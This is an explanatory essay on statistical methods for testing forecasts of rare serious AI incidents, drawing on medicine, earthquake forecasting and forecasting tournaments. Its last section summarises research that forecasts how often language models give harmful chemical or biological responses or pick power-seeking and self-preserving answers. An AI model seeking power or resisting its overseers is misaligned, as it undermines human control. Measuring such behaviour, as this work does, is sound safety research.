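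The rule is common in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. If none of n patients has had a complication, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is 3/n. The rule also works for AI systems if the runs are independent. An agent that completes 1,000 runs without a serious failure could still fail up to three times in every thousand, or 3,000 times in a million runs.

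Seeing no events is strong evidence when many were expected. The McGill University notes include results from a 2002 trial of a vaccine against HPV-16, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. In the main analysis, the vaccinated women had no persistent infections over 1,084 woman-years of observation. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 0.28 infections per 100 woman-years. The trial's planners had assumed that roughly 2% of women a year would be infected without the vaccine, which would have produced about 22 infections.

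The expected number of serious AI incidents is small, so the quiet test is hard to pass. Suppose a forecaster wants to refute the once-a-decade rate by waiting for 30 years without an incident. If the true rate is half as high, one incident every 20 years, the chance of 30 quiet years is only 22%. For that chance to reach 80%, the true rate must be below one incident in 134 years. If an incident does occur, the forecaster can still refute the rate but has to wait longer. The interval tables in the McGill University notes give an upper limit of 4.74 expected events when one has occurred and 6.30 when two have, so refuting the once-a-decade rate would take 47 years with one incident or 63 with two.

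An upper limit is also a poor forecast. If none of ten kinds of serious AI incident has happened in 30 years, the limit for each kind is 0.1 a year, and the ten limits add up to one incident a year. But the limit on the total rate is also 0.1 a year, because no incident of any kind has happened in those 30 years, so adding the limits inflates the risk tenfold. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* mentions a related problem in drug regulation. Regulators' guidance uses the rule of three to assign frequency categories to some side effects that did not appear in trials, which can make those side effects look more common than they are.

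Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such conservative limits can backfire when people reuse them in later predictions or decisions. They recommend combining the data with prior knowledge. A tester who initially found the two forecasters equally credible would, after ten years without incidents, assign a 73% probability to the lower rate and 27% to the higher. The expected rate would be 0.13 incidents a year, less than half the rule-of-three limit of 0.3. However, the result depends on the starting beliefs. This tester gave no weight to rates below 0.1, so the estimate could not fall below 0.1 even after a century without incidents.

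### When AI use keeps growing

The vaccine trial needed at least 31 infections, and it reached that number in a reasonable time by enrolling about 2,350 women. Nobody can plan the number of serious AI incidents like this, but exposure to AI is growing anyway.

Suppose AI use doubles every year, and the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.2 a year describe the level of use when the test begins. If incidents per use stay constant, the incident rate will double every year as well. After T years, total exposure is (2^T − 1)/ln 2 times the exposure in a year at the starting level. After six years that comes to 91 years' worth, which is enough for the test of a doubled rate. The other tests shrink as well:

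| True rate | Years needed at constant use | Years needed if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as high | 301 | 7.7 |
| 2 times | 91 | 6.0 |
| 3 times | 30 | 4.5 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Growth in use shortens the longest tests most, because when use doubles every year, a test that needs twice as much exposure takes only about one more year. The 30 years without an event needed to rule out the lower rate would shrink to about four and a half.

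These gains depend heavily on incidents per use staying constant. In the six-year test, about half of all exposure falls in the final year and three quarters in the final two. The forecasters would have based their rates on the systems in use at the start, but almost all the test data would come from systems built later.

The available data suggest that incidents per use do not stay constant. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index counts of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, growth of about 56% a year. It describes these counts as severe underestimates and presents their rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety checks. But use grew much faster than the counts. The usage index in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* rose 19-fold from 2023 to 2025, and recorded incidents per use fell by more than 80%, an average of 56% a year.

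If use doubled and incidents per use halved each year, the incident rate would stay at 0.1 or 0.2 a year, and the test would again take 91 years. If incidents per use fell faster, the expected number of incidents would shrink each year, and the test might never reach its intended power.

Ignoring such a fall can also make the test favour the wrong forecaster. Suppose use grows 4.4-fold a year, the average growth of the usage index, and both forecasters assume constant incidents per use. Their test appears to need only 3.3 years, with 9 incidents expected under the lower forecast and 18 under the higher. Now suppose the higher forecaster was right about the starting rate, but incidents per use fall by 56% a year. Only 2.4 incidents would then be expected in those 3.3 years. If two occurred, the likelihood ratio would favour the lower forecaster by more than 2,000 to 1, although the lower forecaster's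 starting rate was half the true one.

The forecasters can reduce this danger by stating how they expect incidents per use to change. If both had predicted the 56% fall, their expected counts would still have nearly doubled each year, and the test would take 6.2 years. But they would need good grounds for that prediction. The indices mostly reflect incidents far less severe than the ones in the forecast, and the fall may partly be due to less reporting. The measure of use also has to reflect changes in how people use AI. The usage index includes weekly users of ChatGPT and monthly users of Gemini, so someone who once asked for a recipe and now leaves an agent working for hours counts the same in both years.

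The number of incidents per use can also change within a year. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of undesirable responses in difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide from about 23% to 9%. It is reasonable to assume a constant rate per use for a few months with an unchanged model, but that assumption is very hard to defend over six years.

### When nobody knows the normal rate

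The tests above took the null rate from a forecast. Often there is no forecast, and someone wants to know whether serious incidents have become more frequent. The tester then has to estimate the old rate from past incidents, and there may be very few of them. Three incidents in 30 years give an estimate of 0.1 a year, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.29. That interval includes 0.2, the doubled rate that the test is meant to detect.

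Treating such an estimate as exact produces extra false alarms. Suppose a tester records incidents for 90 years, takes their average as the normal rate, and then applies the 5% test to the next 90 years. Both counts vary by chance, so on the square-root scale the standard deviation of their difference is √2 times what the test assumes. If the true rate hasn't changed, the test will reject the null model about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

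The correct method is the same as in the earlier comparison of two five-year periods, which takes the total number of incidents as fixed and tests how they divide between the periods. If exposure is equal and the rate has doubled, each incident has a two-thirds chance of falling in the second period. At least 37 of 60 incidents would have to fall in the second period to reject an unchanged rate at the 5% level. Physicists have the same problem when they look for a faint signal against a background they know only from measurement. *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance* notes that statisticians had solved the problem long ago, but that most gamma-ray astronomers and particle physicists had missed the solution, with few exceptions.

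This method needs many more incidents. The extra noise multiplies the required gap between the square roots by √2, so the expected count in each period has to double, from 9 to about 18. The exact tables in Breslow and Day put it at 20. At one incident a decade, the baseline period would last 200 years and the test period another 200:

| True rate in the second period | Known baseline | Estimated baseline |
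|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 91 years | 200 + 200 years |
| 3 times | 30 years | 67 + 67 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 9 + 9 years |

A longer test period only partly makes up for a short baseline. Even when the test period is ten times as long as the baseline, detecting a doubled rate requires 11.3 expected incidents in the baseline, or 113 years at one incident a decade. A longer baseline helps more. If the baseline is ten times as long as the test period, the test period needs 10.7 expected incidents at the old rate, not far above the 9 needed when that rate is known.

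AI has no such long baseline. If use has doubled every year, all use before the test starts equals less than a year and a half of use at the starting level. At 0.1 serious incidents a year at that level, we would expect about 0.14 incidents in all that past use, so nearly all of the baseline has to come from future use. If use kept doubling every year, the 400 years would shrink to about eight, with the first seven providing the baseline and the last serving as the test.

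That eight-year comparison is less vulnerable to changing technology than the six-year test of a forecast, because about half of the baseline's exposure would come from its final year. The tester would mainly be comparing one year's AI systems with the next year's. The comparison could show that incidents per use had doubled between the two periods, but not which forecaster had been right about the rate at the start.

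## Comparing forecasters who give probabilities for unlikely events

Testing a forecast rate requires waiting for enough time or usage to accumulate. Forecasting tournaments shorten the wait by asking about hundreds of separate events at once. For example, a forecaster might give each of 50 companies a 2% chance of reporting a serious AI incident this year. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 2% forecast was accurate, so tournaments score every forecast and compare forecasters' average scores.

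### Two scores that reward honesty

The usual choices are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Both appear here as penalties, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the penalties are:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − p)² | p² |
| Logarithmic | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |

Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p. The expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. For the logarithmic score, the slope of the expected penalty with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), so the penalty falls as p rises towards q and grows beyond it.

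Statisticians call such scores proper, and improper ones are easy to invent. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be q + p(1 − 2q), and anyone who believed 2% would do best by saying zero. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) proved in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists had been using, is improper in general. The direction of its bias depends on which other forecasts are in the contest.

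### The forecaster who always says "almost never"

A proper score gives the honest forecaster the best average, but it may do so by a tiny margin. If every event in a tournament has a true probability of 2%, the average penalties are:

| Forecast for every question | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.01996 | 0.139 |
| 1% | 0.0197 | 0.102 |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
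| 5% | 0.0205 | 0.110 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

If each event has a 2% chance of happening, a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero has an expected Brier score of 0.0200, only 0.0004 worse than a forecaster who knows the exact probability. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports that elite human "superforecasters" scored 0.096 on ForecastBench, a set of real-world questions. The score of 0.0200 is better because the questions are easier, since most rare events do not happen, so scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

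The two scores also rank errors differently. The Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability, so if the true probability is 2%, a forecast of 0.1% beats one of 5%. Serafini and colleagues point out that even a forecast of zero beats any forecast above twice the true probability. The logarithmic score depends on ratios and rates 5% much better than 0.1%. For serious AI incidents, where a forecast twenty times too low could be a damaging mistake, the logarithmic score seems the better choice.

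Luck can decide a short contest under either score. If 50 independent events each have a 2% chance of happening, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens, and then whoever gave the lowest probabilities wins on both scores.

A good record on common events does not show that a forecaster's probabilities for rare events are accurate either. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, events given 1% happen 1% of the time, and so on. Hundreds of forecasts near 30% provide no direct check on those at 1%. Calibration charts can hide errors at low probabilities by grouping forecasts into ranges ten percentage points wide, as *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does for three language models and the Metaculus forecasting community. If a forecaster's 1% events happen 3% of the time and an equal number of 8% events happen 6% of the time, the lowest group averages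 4.5% for both forecasts and outcomes, so the chart shows no error.

Checking the 1% forecasts separately requires many forecasts. If events given a 1% chance happen 3% of the time, 100 independent forecasts will still produce one event or none about a fifth of the time.

### Telling 1% from 2%

Suppose one forecaster says 1% to every question, another says 2%, and 2% is correct. Each event that happens doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the second forecaster. Each one that does not happen multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a fall of about 1%. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

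0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.00391

per question, which is also the gap between the two logarithmic penalties in the table above. At that average pace, a ratio of 20 to 1 takes about 765 independent questions, with about 15 events among them. The chance of having reached it by then is slightly below half, and an 80% chance would take roughly 1,500 questions.

Tournaments more often ask whether one forecaster scores better than the other by more than chance would explain. A paired test takes the difference between their penalties on each question and checks whether the average difference is far enough from zero. With a 5% one-sided false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of questions is about

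n = 6.18 × (standard deviation of the difference / average difference)²

where 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)², from the same two points on the normal curve as in the rate test. The logarithmic score has an average difference of 0.00391 and a standard deviation of 0.0985, which gives about 3,900 questions. For the Brier score the figures are 0.0001 and 0.0028, and the answer is about 4,800.

The paired test needs five or six times as many questions as the likelihood ratio because it compares the 2% forecast with a closer alternative, which is much harder to rule out. The likelihood ratio assumes that the true probability is either 1% or 2%. The null model of the paired test is that both forecasters do equally well on average. On the logarithmic score, that would happen if the true probability were 1.44%, so the test has to distinguish 2% from 1.44% rather than from 1%.

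A fixed-length test of 1% against 2% would need about 900 questions, since the previous section found that detecting a doubled rate takes about nine expected events under the lower rate. Raising the null rate to 1.44% increases the number to more than 3,000. The rest of the increase comes from measuring the noise in the scores, which is larger at 2% than at 1.44%. On the Brier score the forecasters are level at 1.5%, which is closer to the true rate of 2%, so that test needs the most questions. With the extra questions, the conclusion does not depend on either forecaster being exactly right.

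Bigger disagreements are far easier to settle. The next table adds a contest between 1% and 10% in which 10% is correct:

| Questions needed | 1% against 2% | 1% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood ratio of 20 | 765 | 21 |
| Paired test, logarithmic score | 3,900 | 150 |
| Paired test, Brier score | 4,800 | 275 |

The 21 questions would produce only about two events on average, so luck would greatly affect the result. There is an 11% chance of no events, which would favour the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1. If the correct probability were 1% instead, it would take 42 questions to reach the same average ratio.

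### When the questions are related

All these numbers assume independent questions, but fifty companies may build on the same few AI models and share their faults.

Let ρ be the correlation between any two questions' score differences, and σ² the variance of each difference. The sum of n differences has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², where the second term comes from the pairs. The average therefore has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the same as the average of

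n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. However large n becomes, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

Even a small correlation between outcomes can greatly reduce the effective number of questions. With ρ = 0.01, the 765 questions provide only as much information as 89 independent ones, and no number of questions could provide more than 100 independent ones would. For events with a 2% chance, this correlation means that learning one has happened raises the probability of another from 2% to 3%, so most people would hardly call the questions related.

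The formula assumes that all questions are equally correlated with each other, which is too pessimistic for a tournament that covers many subjects. Suppose the questions come in groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups. Each group is then worth about seven independent questions, so matching 765 independent questions takes about 2,200 questions in 111 groups. A question on a new subject therefore adds much more information than another question on a subject already covered.

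### How large AI forecasting tournaments are

Recent contests between AI forecasters are too small to detect differences like these, even though they mostly ask about much more common events. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven language models on 104 football matches and found no significant difference between any of the 21 pairs after correcting for the number of comparisons. The models' forecasts were so similar, with an average correlation of 0.943, that the match results gave little evidence about which model was better. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found in simulations that a noisy forecaster would beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

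Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many questions an AI forecaster needs to show that it beats the prices on a prediction market. Detecting an average Brier advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, 0.01 takes 1,392 and 0.005 takes 5,567. Their calculation assumes independent questions with even odds, and forecasts that typically differ from the market price by 15 percentage points. If such a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, the expected advantage is 0.15², or 0.0225, slightly more than the 0.02 in the first case. If the market price is 1% and a forecaster correctly gives 2%, the expected advantage is only 0.0001, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula gives the same 4,800 questions as above. Their paper's leaderboard is simulated, so it isn't evidence of how good real models are.

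*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions from Metaculus's AI tournament for the second quarter of 2025 to test whether deliberation improves language models' forecasts. Depending on the set-up, the test had 80% power to detect differences in logarithmic penalty of 0.023 to 0.061. The 1% and 2% forecasters differ by only 0.0039. At 202 questions a quarter, it would take almost five years to collect 3,900 questions, and every one would have to concern an independent event with a 2% chance.

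Published estimates of how many questions are needed also need checking. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for signs that language models' biases had spread to human forecasters. With 179 questions, it had 23% power to detect an effect of the size it observed, and it suggests that about 500 questions would give 80%. But the observed effect was 0.023, with a standard error of 0.025. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, as it normally does, 80% power would take about 1,300 questions.

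### Judging forecasters only by disasters

When informative events are this rare, judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened favors those who overstate the risk. Suppose 1,000 questions each have a true probability of 2%, and an honest forecaster says 2% every time while an alarmist says 50%. On the 20 or so events that happen, the alarmist's logarithmic penalty is 0.69 and the honest forecaster's is 3.91. Over all 1,000 questions, the alarmist's average penalty is still 0.69, while the honest forecaster's is 0.098.

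*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem and showed it in a simulation. A "perfect" forecaster knew the true distribution behind each outcome. An "extremist" had the same information but always shifted the forecast upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the perfect forecaster's logarithmic penalty was 1.22 and the extremist's was 5.90 (lower is better). On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist's penalty was 1.88 and the perfect forecaster's was 2.30. This reversal disappeared when outcomes were highly predictable, but few people would describe serious AI incidents that way.

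Testers usually avoid this bias by selecting questions based on the forecasts, never the outcomes. For example, a tester can fairly examine every question to which someone gave a probability above 10%, including those where the event didn't happen. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that selecting by outcome gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate, because if they are scrutinized only after a catastrophe, nobody checks their false alarms.

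Honest forecasters can also suffer for giving low probabilities that were correct. In April 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and the scientists were finally acquitted in 2015. Serafini and colleagues cite an estimate, calculated in the days before the earthquake, that the probability of one above magnitude 5.5 in the area was about 0.1%. One earthquake could not show whether that estimate was too low.

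Some proper scores give extra weight to extreme outcomes without encouraging forecasters to exaggerate. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, these scores put the perfect forecaster back in first place, but they did not make the tests more powerful. When the extra weight fell only on very extreme outcomes, tests using the ordinary logarithmic score detected the better forecast much more often than tests using the weighted scores.

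### How seismologists compare rival models

Earthquake models give an expected number of earthquakes for each cell of a map, which is close to the probability of an earthquake there when the number is small. CSEP, the international testing programme, began with tests of one model at a time. The number test adds up the forecast over the whole map and checks whether the observed total would be unusual for a Poisson count with that mean. The likelihood test multiplies the Poisson probabilities of the counts in all the cells and compares the product with those for records simulated from the same model, so it can detect a model that gets the total right but puts the earthquakes in the wrong places.

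Ranking models by these tests can be misleading. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (Bray and Schoenberg, 2013) describes a comparison of five models where the model with the highest likelihood also had the lowest P value on the likelihood test. The test compares each model with its own simulations, so the standard changes from model to model.

A ratio test compares two models directly, but it also uses each in turn as the null model, so it can reject both. *On the Testing of Seismicity Models* (Molchan, 2011) gives an example. Model A puts 1.9% of earthquakes in one cell and 0.1% in another, model B has the two figures reversed, and the models agree everywhere else. Among 300 earthquakes, the expected counts in the two cells are 5.7 and 0.3 under A, and the reverse under B. If three earthquakes occur in each cell, the test rejects A in favour of B and B in favour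 of A. The sensible conclusion is that both models are wrong about those cells.

Paired comparisons ask only which model scores better. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* applied one, the Diebold–Mariano test, to five models for Italy. Each day from April 2005 to May 2020, the models forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above over the next week in each of 8,993 cells. There were 262 such earthquakes. Three of the models, LM, FCM and LG, were separate entries, and SMA and LRWA were weighted averages of those three. The score was a version of the logarithmic penalty for counts. LRWA did best and LG worst, and the test separated seven of the ten pairs at the 5% level. These are the three it could not separate, with two that it could:

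| Pair, better model first | Difference in average penalty | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|
| LRWA and LM | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| LM and SMA | 0.020 | 0.27 |
| LM and FCM | 0.084 | 0.06 |
| SMA and FCM | 0.064 | 0.01 |
| LM and LG | 0.308 | 0.01 |

The gap between LM and FCM was larger than the gap between SMA and FCM, but only the SMA-FCM gap was statistically significant. SMA is partly made of FCM, so their scores probably rose and fell together, which made the difference between them less noisy.

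LM outscored FCM by an average of 0.253 units of log-likelihood per earthquake, or about 66 over 262 earthquakes. That is a likelihood ratio of more than 10²⁸ to 1, yet the paired test found no significant difference between the models at the 5% level. The ratio would be convincing only if the earthquakes were independent Poisson events and one of the models were exactly right. Earthquakes come in sequences, such as those in central Italy in 2009 and 2016, so the sample provides far fewer than 262 independent comparisons.

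CSEP's older T-test found a difference between the forecasters in all ten pairs. To check the test, the researchers built two artificial forecasters that were equally good by design. Each day, they randomly assigned the FCM forecast to one and the LG forecast to the other. In 400 simulated comparisons, the T-test found a difference 46.5% of the time, although its false-alarm rate should have been 10%. Using only Monday forecasts, so that the weeks no longer overlapped, raised the figure to 53%. The test had estimated the noise only from cells where earthquakes occurred.

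The Italian results also show that calibration can differ between low and high forecasts. LG and the two averages tended to forecast too many earthquakes where their forecasts were low and too few where they were high. A check that pooled all their forecasts could have missed both errors, because the two partly cancel.

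## Using small incidents to test claims about large ones

The tests described so far need rare events to happen, whether the tester waits for them or asks about many at once. Small incidents are much more common. If incidents become rarer at a steady rate as they become more severe, the small ones can show roughly how often to expect the large ones.

### The Gutenberg–Richter law

A magnitude-frequency law is a rule for how quickly events become rarer as they become more severe. For earthquakes, seismologists use the Gutenberg–Richter law:

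log₁₀ N(≥m) = a − bm

Here N(≥m) is the number of earthquakes of magnitude m or above, a sets the overall level of activity, and b is the slope. If b is 1, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Five of the twelve Italian forecasts that Werner and colleagues tested assumed that b was 1 everywhere.

Magnitude is a logarithm, so the law looks different for harm measured in deaths or dollars. If s is the severity and m = log₁₀ s, the law becomes

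N(≥s) = 10^a × s^(−b)

which is a power law. With a slope of 1, incidents that cause ten times the damage are ten times rarer.

This can serve as a null model in which large incidents are the rare end of the process that produces small ones. Suppose a catalogue lists 200 AI incidents in two years that each caused at least $1 million in damage. California's threshold for catastrophic damage is $1 billion, which is 1,000 times higher. With a slope of 1, the expected number of billion-dollar incidents over the same period is 0.2. The probability of seeing none is 82%. Seeing one would not be very surprising either, but the probability of two or more is only 1.8%.

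### Estimating the slope

If the law holds above a threshold s₀, the probability density of severity s is b × s₀^b / s^(b+1). Multiplying the densities of N independent incidents and taking the logarithm gives

N ln b − b × Σ ln(sᵢ/s₀)

plus terms that do not depend on b. The best estimate is the slope that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = N / Σ ln(sᵢ/s₀)

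The second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the slope b is −N/b², where N is the number of incidents, so the standard error of the slope is about b/√N. For 200 incidents and a slope of 1, the standard error is 0.07 and the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 1.14.

A small error in the slope becomes a large one when the forecaster extrapolates. The share of incidents at least x times as severe as the threshold is x^(−b), so the 95% interval for that share extends above and below the estimate by a factor of about

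exp(1.96 × b × ln x / √N)

For a slope of 1, the factors are:

| Incidents above the threshold | 10 times as severe | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 21 | 430 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 46 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

If the law holds that far, 200 incidents are enough to estimate the frequency of incidents 1,000 times as severe to within a factor of 2.6. A direct count would need about four of those severe incidents to be equally precise, but a sample of 200 would contain only 0.2 on average.

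In this example, the law predicts one billion-dollar incident a decade, with an interval from 0.4 to 2.6. Both forecasts in the running example, one and two a decade, fall inside that interval. If the forecasters agree that 100 incidents a year cause at least $1 million in damage, the first forecast implies a slope of 1.0 and the second a slope of 0.9. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power would need about 550 incidents to tell those slopes apart. Collecting them would take five and a half years at 100 a year, compared with 91 years for a test that counts only billion-dollar incidents.

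That is an enormous saving, but it rests on a difference of 0.1 in the slope, which errors in the data could easily produce.

### Why similar severity laws are hard to separate

A modest catalogue can reveal little about the slope, as the magnitude test in the Italian experiment shows. The test works like the likelihood test but uses only the mix of magnitudes. Werner and colleagues found that it could not reject any forecast over periods ranging from five to 57 years.

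One five-year period had only three earthquakes, and the ten-year periods had between 8 and 23. Even with the 83 earthquakes in 57 years, a test of the slope would have 80% power only if the true slope were about 30% steeper than the forecast's. The test could not distinguish between the five forecasts with a slope of 1, because they predicted the same mix of sizes.

Rival laws make similar predictions for most earthquakes because most earthquakes are only just above the threshold. The Italian tests used a threshold of magnitude 4.95. With a slope of 1, about eight of 83 earthquakes would exceed that threshold by more than one unit, compared with about five for a slope of 1.2. The expected numbers above magnitude 7 are 0.7 and 0.3. Random variation would easily hide either difference.

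The 106-year catalogue was more informative because it included three earthquakes above magnitude 7. Among 183 earthquakes, a slope of 1 would produce three or more that large 22% of the time, while a slope of 1.2 would do so only 3% of the time. The test rejected four forecasts, two of which had slopes steeper than 1, while a plain Gutenberg–Richter law with a slope of 1 passed. But the result depended mostly on those three earthquakes, so an error in their recorded magnitudes could change it.

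### Errors and gaps in the record

In *Magnitude Uncertainties Impact Seismic Rate Estimates, Forecasts and Predictability Experiments*, Werner and Sornette (2007) compared the magnitudes that two respected catalogues listed for the same 4,923 earthquakes. The magnitudes typically differed by about 0.07 units, but large differences were too common for either catalogue's errors to follow a normal curve.

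Werner and Sornette were mainly concerned with short-term forecasts of aftershocks. The expected number of aftershocks grows exponentially with the magnitude of the main earthquake. If it grows tenfold per unit of magnitude, overestimating the magnitude by 0.3 doubles the forecast. When they simulated forecasts made from noisy magnitudes, the CSEP tests rejected them more often than the stated false-alarm rate allowed.

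Magnitude errors also affect a severity law, because small events outnumber large ones and errors therefore push more events above any threshold than below it. Werner and Sornette suggest a double-sided exponential distribution for these errors and put its scale at 0.1 to 0.3. With a slope of 1, such errors would raise the count above a high threshold by 6% to 91% without changing the slope.

Much larger errors would change the slope as well. If the error distribution has the same shape and the true slope is 1, this happens when the average error exceeds a factor of 2.7 in either direction. Mistakes rather than real harm would then determine the slope among the most severe entries. Estimates of AI harm could easily be that uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate chatbot harms, the top of its range for 2025 was eleven times the bottom.

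The choice of scale matters too. Several Italian teams calibrated their forecasts on moment magnitude, although the experiment used local magnitude, and they predicted too many earthquakes. Werner and colleagues used a conversion that would turn a slope of 1 in moment magnitude into 0.81 in local magnitude. An AI forecaster who switched from deaths to dollars would similarly need a new slope.

Unrecorded small events are another source of error. Even seismometers miss some small earthquakes, especially soon after a large one. Analysts therefore estimate the magnitude above which a catalogue is complete and discard everything below it. For the long Italian catalogue, that magnitude was a conservative 4.5.

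AI incident databases probably miss small incidents more often than large ones, because minor incidents are less likely to make the news. Suppose a database records half of all incidents at the severity threshold, and the share rises steadily to 100% for incidents ten times as severe. If the true slope is 1, the estimate will be 0.82, and the fitted power law will predict 2.3 times the true number of incidents at or above 1,000 times the threshold.

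The tester could correct for unrecorded small incidents by using only incidents at least ten times the original threshold, where the record is complete. But only about 30 of the 200 recorded incidents would remain, and the prediction would be uncertain by a factor of about 5 instead of 2.6. The tester would also have to know where the record becomes complete, which is hard to establish for a database built from news reports.

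### What AI severity ratings can support

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database. Its *Harm Taxonomy* has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 kinds of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an earlier version with ten kinds of harm. The model first summarised each incident and identified the harms. It then rated those harms in a separate step, without seeing the original reports' commentary, which had contributed to mistakes.

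These ratings rank incidents, but a slope also depends on how much worse each level is than the one below. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, warn against treating the levels as equally spaced. In the June 2026 data they analysed, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents were rated level 1 for direct financial harm and 10 were rated level 5.

If all 332 incidents outside level 1 were at level 2 or higher, about one in 33 of them reached level 5. If the minimum loss for level 5 is 33 times the minimum for level 2, the slope is 1. If it is 1,000 times the minimum for level 2, the slope is only 0.5, and a thousandfold increase in severity would make incidents about 33 times rarer instead of 1,000 times rarer. The same ratings therefore support very different predictions about large incidents.

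Using the numerical limits of each level would solve part of this problem. Mylius says the scale has quantifiable criteria, so a tester could estimate a slope from the number of incidents between known dollar limits. Harms to civil rights or democratic norms are much harder to quantify this way. Combining different kinds of harm would not help, because Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad across them.

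A top level can also hide most of the variation that matters. The highest level for financial loss on a related scale, which MIT FutureTech used in a survey of experts, ran from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, so two incidents in that level could differ a hundredfold.

The ratings are also unreliable. In early spot checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and that a few were much further off. If the model mistakenly rated 1% of the 1,166 level 1 incidents as level 5, it would add about 12 false catastrophes, more than the ten it recorded.

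Human experts also disagree with each other. For the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently gave each of ten incidents ten severity ratings. Their agreement was 0.31 on a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements most heavily. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' eventual consensus at least that well, but 0.31 is a low standard.

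For now, the ratings are useful for finding severe incidents to examine, but they cannot support a prediction about incidents 1,000 times as severe. A catalogue of deaths or dollar losses, with a range for each estimate, would be a much better basis for a severity law.

### Extrapolating a model's rare behaviours

Severity is easier to measure when researchers can test an AI model directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used a few hundred test queries to forecast the highest risk among tens of thousands of queries. It measures each query's risk by its elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's response will show a particular unwanted behaviour. This measure can be useful even when no test query has produced that behaviour.

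The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for every test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each one.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would exceed, then convert it back to a probability.

The third step is the Gutenberg–Richter law with this score in place of magnitude. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing a behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A behaviour that looked practically impossible in the test would then have a 10% chance of appearing in response to that last query.

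In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful response among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They report that it was that close 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

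The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also forecast too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

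The straight line was much better than the bell curve at forecasting how often a query would exceed a chosen risk level. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, while the bell curve's was between 3.3 and 4. Its advantage was smaller in tests of whether a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. A developer would most need a forecast when no test prompt had raised the probability of such an answer above 50%, and in those cases the straight line's average error was 14 percentage points, against 18 for the bell curve.

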